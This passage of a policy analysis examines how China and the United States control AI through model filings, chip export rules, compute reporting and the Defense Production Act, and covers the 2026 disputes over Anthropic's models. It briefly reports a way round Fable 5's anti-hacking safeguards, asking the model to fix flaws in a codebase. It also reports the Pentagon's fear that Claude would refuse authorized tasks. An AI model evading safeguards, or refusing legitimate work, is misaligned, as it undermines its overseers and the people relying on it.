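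These totals leave out the older algorithm register, which grows much faster. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of the registry data from 2025, put approvals of generative tools at 250 to 300 a month. The number of filings also differs from the number of models, since one model can support several services and one company can file many times. Alibaba had 66 entries in Trivium's data, while DeepSeek, whose models startled the industry that year, had three.

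The lists include only successful registrations. The technology news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45 per cent of them had been registered. Bit Wise warns against assuming that the rest were refused, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. The lists therefore show how many services the CAC lets through, but not how many it holds back or for how long.

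Rising numbers of filings can be read as tighter control, because more companies have to submit to the state, or as looser control, because the state is approving more products, and faster. Local officials have a motive to approve, since they treat filings as an economic achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government boasted in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) that the capital had 30 per cent of the country's filed models. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to simplify the process and cut companies' costs.

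### Inspections, and a law for the whole life cycle

In 2026 the police began inspecting services that had already filed. Lianhe Zaobao's *Over 60 Per Cent of Inspected Firms Have AI Training-Data Compliance Problems* reports a 6 December statement from the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry said its inspectors had found faults in the source, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 per cent of the companies they visited, and that more than 200 AI services had failed to meet China's general cybersecurity grading rules. It reminded companies that filing is an admission procedure, not proof of safety, and that a business using another company's filed model must still register its own product.

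Inspectors who check for leaks and weak passwords and review data records are doing ordinary regulatory work. The police also complained that most operators focus on preventing models from producing unacceptable content and neglect security. This was predictable, because the filing process concentrates on content.

China still has no general AI law. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, issued a statement about speeding up work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's digest *AI Monthly* (2026). In November the news site ifeng reported the agency's renewed promise and a plan to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

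The phrase "life cycle" could cover very different powers. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) lists deployment, operation, upgrades and termination among the life-cycle stages covered by the measures on human-like AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. A general law that covered only those four stages would extend the present system to updates and withdrawals. If it also required approval for training, it would create a training licence, which China's filing rules don't contain.

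On 9 November, the CAC also opened a single online system for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain. Its *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies* (2026) gives convenience as the reason, which is believable after years of overlapping procedures. The system will also make it easier for officials to compare a company's filings. A field for training chips or compute in the new forms would be a sign that the state is moving to control compute.

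### Registers that only inform

The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets welfare benefits. Before selling one, the provider enters its name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. For most of these systems, the provider carries out the legal checks itself. No official has to approve the entry. Registration was due to become mandatory in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules.

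In the EU, public authorities must also register their use of high-risk AI systems, so the database shows citizens some of what the state does with AI. Entries on policing, migration and border control are a large exception, because they go into a section that only officials can read. China's lists give citizens no information about the state's own use of AI.

American states also collect filings from frontier developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's law, due to take effect in 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois' governor signed an AI safety law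 in July 2026. California officials can't stop a model over what they read in a filing, but they can seek a fine if the developer broke the reporting rules or its own published framework.

California's law covers companies' internal use of models, but China's filing system does not, since a Chinese developer can use an unreleased model without telling the CAC. California's government may be entitled to know more about frontier compute than the Chinese government learns from filings.

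### When registration is a strong sign

A public register of algorithms is weak evidence that a state is taking control. Governments register medicines, aircraft and companies without wanting to run those industries, and China's 2022 requirement to file algorithms after launch was hard to distinguish from those registers. If China had required nothing more, the filing would have been about equally likely whether or not the state was taking control (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

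Registration is much stronger evidence of state control when a company needs approval to operate. Scholars disagree about whether China required such approval. Angela Huyue Zhang, an expert on Chinese regulation, cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Zhang and Sheehan may have been describing different filings, since Bit Wise found the algorithm filing largely a formality and the large-model filing demanding. For public chatbots, Sheehan's reading fits the later evidence better. The Guangzhou guide provides for two rounds of testing, and the police call filing an admission procedure.

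China's system is thus close to the de facto licensing described earlier in the American debate. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, warns that a safety review "can drift into a licensing regime" unless it is narrow and transparent, and recommends statutory limits, appeal rights and timelines. The Chinese case supports the warning, because the drift happened with almost no change in the law's text between Article 24 of the 2022 rules and Article 17 of the 2023 rules.

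Approval gives a state more power if the company must seek it again after each update. If each approval took two months, a developer that released a new version every four months would have its newest model off the market half the time. Chinese rules require companies to update a filing when the details change. In July 2026, for example, Sina Tech's *Announcement on Seven Filed On-Device Generative AI Services* (2026) listed Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, for phones. By November the filing also covered tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's *133 New Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026).

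But companies don't seem to go back to the CAC for every new model. Its announcement for September and October recorded only one changed filing on a list of more than 1,100 services. Many of those services must have received better models in that time. DeepSeek also had only three entries in 2025, fewer than the number of models it had released. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between officials and companies after launch, which may serve the same purpose less visibly.

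China's assessment tests whether a model gives politically acceptable answers. This is strong evidence that the state wants to control what public chatbots say, but much weaker evidence that it wants to control compute. The Chinese government controlled newspapers, search engines and social media long before it cared about training runs, so a wish to censor would explain nearly everything in the filing system.

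Like any release licence, the filing gives officials some indirect power over training. Bit Wise notes, however, that companies can concentrate on business customers, where the hurdles are lower, or launch abroad while they wait. These options could narrow. DeepSeek and MiniMax had to register with the commerce ministry before releasing models abroad in October 2026. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee has been planning security guidelines for AI chips. If the CAC began to refuse filings because of the chips a company used, registration would become a way to direct compute.

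The six tests give these results:

| Test | China's algorithm filing | China's large-model filing | EU high-risk database | California's developer filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse without penalty? | No | No | No | No |
| Does the power apply before training? | No, the filing follows launch | No, before release | No power to block | No power to block |
| Does the state keep weights or direct chips? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No | No |
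| Are the criteria published and equal? | Partly, since "public opinion" is vague | Standards yes, official tests no | Yes | Yes |
| Can a court review decisions? | In principle | In principle, but refusals are informal | Yes | Yes |
| Does the power expire? | No | No | No | No |

China, the EU and California differ little in the first, third and last rows. But if the agency never replies, a provider in the EU can keep selling, while a company waiting for its large-model filing to go through in China can't launch.

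In the court row, "in principle" overstates the protection companies have in China. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but a company told only to adjust its model and apply again has no formal refusal to challenge. The Interim Measures have been in force for more than three years and have no end date.

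## What signs appear at the chips and data centres?

Chinese officials examine a model when its developer wants to offer it to the public. Officials who monitor chips and data centres can act earlier, and they can reach companies that never release a model, because training a frontier model requires chips. The measures below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What the state gains | Who would notice first | Where it would show |
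|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reporting | A list of the biggest clusters and their owners | The owners | Draft forms in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal |
| Customer checks | The names behind rented chips | Cloud customers who get questions about their ownership | Providers' terms of service |
| Location tracking | The whereabouts of each chip | Data-centre engineers | Software release notes, supply contracts |
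| Licences for chips and computing | A veto over who gets them | Chip sellers | Export rules, companies' warnings to investors |
| Government shares | Votes, a veto or a board seat | Investors | Securities filings, company registers |
| Priority and allocation orders | First place in the queue, then control of the queue | Customers whose deliveries slip | Purchase orders with a government rating |
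| Requisition | The chips themselves | The owner's staff | Court claims for compensation |

Shares are the hardest to place, since some carry no votes and give a government less power than a licence does.

### Clusters and customers

Before President Trump revoked it, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations a second. The machines had to share one data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. At the H100's speed, the threshold works out as:

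10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

The training run in the licensing example used about as many chips and passed 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for reporting a run, so the two duties covered mostly the same companies. But a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings did not have to report a cluster, even if it trained one model across both.

A requirement to report large clusters is a weak sign on its own, because a safety regulator would also want to know where they are. It is a stronger sign if owners must also report who is using the chips and for what. Other governments are starting to collect such data. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

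Customer checks come from banking, where the law has long required them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 instead requires chip exporters to obtain records of an overseas data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply them, the exporter has to assume the worst. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains a model for a Chinese company. To comply, a provider needs to know what its customers are training and for whom.

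Cloud customers would be the first to notice these checks, when a provider began asking about their shareholders. The November rule concerns foreign data centres. If Commerce extended the checks to Americans renting chips at home, or had providers send it the answers automatically, it would be building a record of who trains what in the United States.

### Tracking chips

A licence covers a sale, but officials can't easily see where a chip goes afterwards. The Chip Security Act, a bill in both houses of Congress, would require exported AI chips to include a way of verifying their location. One method uses timing. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

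maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a computer's message within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 kilometres from that computer. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

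The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, opposes the bill. SIA (2026) called the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. That trust was already in doubt in China, where the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. It has since moved voluntarily towards tracking. Lau and colleagues report that in late 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips.

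Requiring chips to have a digital permit that officials renew every month would be a much stronger sign of state control than requiring them to report their location, because the government could stop a chip from working by refusing to renew its permit. The sign would be stronger still if the rule covered chips sold at home. Data-centre engineers would find out first, because their machines would need a connection to whoever issued the permits.

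### American chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, has required licences to send the best AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing to the whole world. Under this AI Diffusion Rule, 18 close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most others had a quota of 790 million TPP each until 2027. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100, that is:

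990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

The quota was therefore about 50,000 H100s for each country.

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, which their developers don't publish, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. A US cloud company that wanted blanket permission to expand abroad had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of allies. This was a limited form of allocation, because the state was deciding where private companies could put their own chips.

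In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, observe that the department cited burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy but didn't discuss the weapons risks the rule was supposed to reduce. They argue that the US government never defined the danger precisely, so a compute threshold was easy to bargain away. They also doubt that the threshold measured the danger, since Ukraine's army uses small AI models on chips about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Even if they are right about weapons, compute rules can still give a state control over large general-purpose models, which need big clusters.

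In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms the following month. Officials would review applications case by case, and a seller's shipments to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. Buyers would have to pass checks, and the chips would be tested in the United States first. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that a House committee chair released in November 2026. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending H200s to China.

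Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they appeared free to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to China.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to close this gap. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. In H100s, the threshold is:

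12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is far below the scale of frontier training, since 758 H100s running at 30 per cent of full speed would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But those chips could run 23 copies of a model with a trillion weights. The rule counts the combined capacity of data centres that a company links, which closes the gap in the 2023 order for clusters split between two buildings. It exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content.

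The duty also applies after the sale, so a foreign data centre that starts renting more than this amount to a Chinese company needs permission for chips it already owns. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that data centres already providing "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, though the rule doesn't define "significant". Exporters also now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient is an American company. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirement for model weights.

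It isn't clear that BIS has the power to do all this. Export law covers goods, software and technology that move from one party to another, and BIS used to advise that renting out computing power transferred none of these. The rule treats a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same building. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce license remote access directly, but it isn't law. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, and a company challenging the rule in court would surely cite that support.

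BIS also says a 2023 rule already covered much of this renting. The rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from China, and BIS now interprets that phrase to include any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

Congress may go further in the annual defence bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences for China. A later version, described by Lau and colleagues, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them. Either version would reduce the executive's discretion, and a ban would also leave officials with fewer licences to bargain over.

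### How controls on foreigners work at home

Export rules on chips also give the government information about American companies, which often have to comply with them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption for American companies in the five countries requires monthly reports, so Commerce will learn how many advanced chips American cloud companies are installing there. Officials also need American sales figures to enforce the cap on sales to China, which is set at half the volume sold in the United States. Each licence application gives them the name of a buyer and a number of chips.

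The state can also use licences as leverage over a company's conduct at home. Nvidia's foreign sales need approval from the same administration that regulates AI in the United States, so a chief executive who wants a licence has reason to cooperate on other matters. The new reading of the 2023 rule strengthens this leverage, because any exporter that relied on the old reading may now be liable, and BIS can choose which ones to pursue. Under the November rule, BIS can also send an "is informed" letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports.

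US export law also applies inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export. This is how the June order on Anthropic's models led to a shutdown for Americans too, although it concerned only foreigners.

Companies can also influence the state. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a published blacklist of foreign companies. If Nvidia did influence the case, that would be regulatory capture, the opposite of the state control discussed here.

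Export controls by themselves are weak evidence that a state wants to control its own AI companies. The United States has had them since the 1940s, and rivalry with China is enough to explain most of the recent ones. They would be stronger evidence if officials used them for a domestic purpose, for example by adding a condition about a company's American products to its licence to export to Malaysia. The public might not learn of such a condition, because export licences aren't normally published, but a listed company would probably have to tell its investors if the condition affected its business enough.

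### Government shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the American chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grants the government had promised but not yet paid. The shares came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Outsiders could read the terms within days because Intel had to file them with the securities regulator.

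A 1 per cent stake can give a state more control than a larger one. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and appointed one of its three directors. Reporters found the deal in China's company register. Vetoes and board seats in the shareholder agreement are therefore better signs of state control than the size of the stake.

A government may be able to influence who runs a major chip company without owning shares in it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and five days later the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. It reversed that decision by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Nobody has shown that export licences played a part.

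A government that takes a share of the revenue from each H200 sold to China has a financial reason to approve the sale, even if its security officials might advise against it.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest American law for directing private industry without owning it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that Congress has gradually widened the Act's definition of national defence, so it now covers preparing for and recovering from natural disasters and terrorist attacks.

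Information demands, which the Biden administration used for training runs and clusters, are its mildest power. Republicans called even that overreach.

A priority order goes further. A government agency puts a rating on a purchase, and the supplier has to deliver it before any order without one. The supplier then passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon does this routinely for ordinary military equipment and software, so a rated order for computing time would be weak evidence unless it was very large. Suppose the Pentagon took 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in the licensing example. A 90-day training run would then take:

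90 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5 days

The developer would fall about three weeks behind its competitors. Its customers couldn't sue over deliveries that the order delayed, because the Act protects companies that obey. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, about the cost of three minutes on the example cluster, but its managers also face up to a year in prison.

The same section of the Act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and make companies accept contracts. Under a priority order, a company must fill the government's order first, while allocation lets officials decide who gets supplies at all. They could tell Nvidia which laboratories may buy its next 500,000 chips. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way in the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t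 Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these broader powers as largely untested.

The main legal dispute is whether the government can demand something a company doesn't already make. Some agencies have assumed it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that the Act doesn't clearly say so, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when officials claim vast powers under vague laws. The regulations also let a company reject a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

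This dispute became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. If officials want an existing model without the company's usage restrictions, they can argue that they are buying the same product on different terms. The company can answer that it has never sold such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government here. The government would have a much weaker case for ordering the company to retrain the model, because the result looks like a new product and a court might also find that the order forced the company to express views it rejects.

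Orders for compute raise fewer of these problems. A cloud company already sells chip time, so it could hardly claim that the government was demanding a new service. A laboratory that uses all its chips itself would have a better argument. Computing time is therefore probably the easiest thing for the government to take from an AI company under the Act. Customers would notice before the public did, because capacity they had booked would no longer be available.

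The government may not need to win any of these arguments. Baker observes that a company may agree just because the government could use the Act, and a threat alone produces no rated purchase order for anyone to find.

The Defense Production Act also lets competing companies make joint plans under government sponsorship and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. In June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, Trump authorised the Defense Secretary to use this provision for munitions. A similar agreement among AI laboratories to pool their chips would be voluntary in name, but it could lead to the single merged project that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

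Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran through September 2026. The text of any renewal is worth checking for a clause that names AI models or computing services.

### Requisition

The 1950 Act originally let the president take private property outright, with compensation. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains that Congress phased out its early provisions on price controls and property seizure, leaving more targeted tools. Other laws still allow some seizures in wartime.

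Requisition would be the easiest sign to recognise and the least likely to come first. The chips are of little use without staff, software and electricity contracts, and allocation would give the government the same computing power while the company kept managing it. The owner could also sue for compensation. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier, taking 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $432 million. Staff would already know about the seizure because they would be taking orders from someone else, and court papers would make it public unless a judge sealed them.

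### How China directs compute

China's government influences which chips companies buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Two months later, according to Reuters, officials told data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if the project was less than 30 per cent complete.

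A state can reasonably choose the chips for a data centre it pays for, but when Beijing tells ByteDance what to buy with its own money, it is controlling private compute. Beijing is probably trying to support Chinese chip makers and end its dependence on American ones, but its guidance also gives it a say in how much computing power each company has. It gave companies this guidance without publishing a rule, so outsiders had to look for evidence in press leaks and foreign suppliers' sales figures.

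The state also builds and connects data centres. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, set up eight national hubs so that users in the crowded east could draw on cheaper power further west. In 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to link the country's public computing power into one standardized network by 2028. If the network only lists spare capacity, it will work like a booking service, but if private clouds had to join and officials could decide whose jobs ran first, the state would be allocating compute across the whole country.

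Export controls give Beijing another way to control its own companies. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign users through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

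The draft could therefore require a Chinese laboratory to get approval before installing its best model in a data centre in Singapore. It came a month before the United States deleted its own general licence for exporting weights. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it wanted to prevent misuse, which is believable and supported by the exemptions. But Chinese companies that depend on foreign customers will have to satisfy one more ministry.

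### Public investment and command

Governments also buy chips for researchers and small companies to use. The EU plans a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows loans, loan guarantees and direct purchases to expand supply.

Spending of this kind differs from command because private owners can still use their own chips as they like. To take invented numbers, if a country has 2 million AI chips and the state adds 100,000, the state can direct about 5 per cent of the total. It would control about the same share if it requisitioned 100,000 of the existing chips, but private users would lose them.

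The difference between buying chips and compelling their supply is smaller when chips are scarce. If chip makers can produce only 500,000 more that year, a government that buys 100,000 of them leaves a fifth less for everyone else without compelling anyone. Conditions on public money can also act as a form of command. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips, while those using Nvidia's did not qualify. A private company could still refuse, but it might pay up to twice as much for electricity as a competitor that complied.

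## How far did the United States go in 2026?

The US government already has laws that would let it ration chips, but in 2026 it used its power mainly on finished models. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for restricting how the armed forces could use its model Claude, and in June the Commerce Department forced the company's two newest models offline for 18 days. Two weeks into that shutdown, OpenAI held back a launch at officials' request. The administration says its scheme for reviewing new models is voluntary, but critics call it licensing.

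### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Under that law, officials could have tried to obtain the model without Anthropic's restrictions, or even to make the company retrain it.

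No order under the Act became public. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since officials would invoke the Act to get a product they needed and apply the label to exclude one they distrusted. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after the announcement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

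The department had made its designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" against a company whose products posed no meaningful threat (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that it was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about the military use of AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

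The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude, though other federal agencies may still use it.

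The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could now use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the reasoning could apply to any of them. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar objection in October, when they asked the court to reconsider, and argued that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it.

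The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A government that stops buying a product is acting as a customer, which is weak evidence that it is taking control. The designation goes further because it also limits what other companies may use when they work for the Pentagon. It gave the state no say over which models Anthropic trained or sold to the public, but it showed other AI companies what could happen if they refused.

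### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Such a model can help defenders find software flaws before criminals do, but it can also help criminals, so officials wanted to see the next one before it was widely available. The administration began drafting an order on early access.

Earlier drafts had set 90 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Mozilla estimates that closed models lead open ones by just over four months. If so, a 90-day wait would have used up nearly three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day wait about a quarter.

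President Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders preceded the change. The president shortened the government's early access at the industry's urging, which is evidence against a settled plan to take control.

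Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its 30 days of voluntary access apply to "covered" models, whose hacking abilities pass the classified threshold. The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Officials also help the developer choose those partners, which gives the government some influence over who gets a new model first.

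In the Federal Register text, the order's clause against compulsory licensing covers only the section on the testing scheme. Another clause preserves each department's existing legal authority, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

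By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model for the general public with strong safeguards against being used for hacking. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments had both reviewed it before its release. Another company then told officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

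Accounts of what happened next differ. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. By his account, the flaw made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and the government imposed controls reluctantly. An official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

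Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to the company, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the test results, which neither side has published in full.

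Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This was far wider than usual, as Commerce had often sent such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China. Commerce doesn't publish these letters or invite comments before sending them, and Egan explains that they often come before broader public rules.

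According to the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) also reports that Lutnick warned of misuse by foreign military intelligence. But the letter contained no details of the flaw that prompted it.

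Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick applied this idea to the models, so a French engineer in California needed the same permission to type a question into Fable 5 as one in Paris. Anthropic's foreign staff also needed it.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone within hours because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is but not their nationality, and many employees may share one business account. As a result, millions of Americans lost access even though the order did not cover them.

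On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. For a few days, the US government decided by name which customers could have a private company's product.

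The controls on both models ended on 30 June, when Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes an 18-day standoff. A government that wanted permanent control of the models would have had little reason to give it up so quickly. A panic, or a dispute over one flaw, explains the episode at least as well as a plan to take control does.

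### Was the letter lawful?

Lawyers agree that Commerce may send "is informed" letters but disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. Users of Fable 5 sent text to Anthropic's computers and got text back, and never received the model's weights or source code. BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote.

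Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology doesn't count as a release of it. Commerce's best reply is probably that if a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by training on its answers, giving foreigners access begins to look like giving them the technology. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories use this technique, called distillation.

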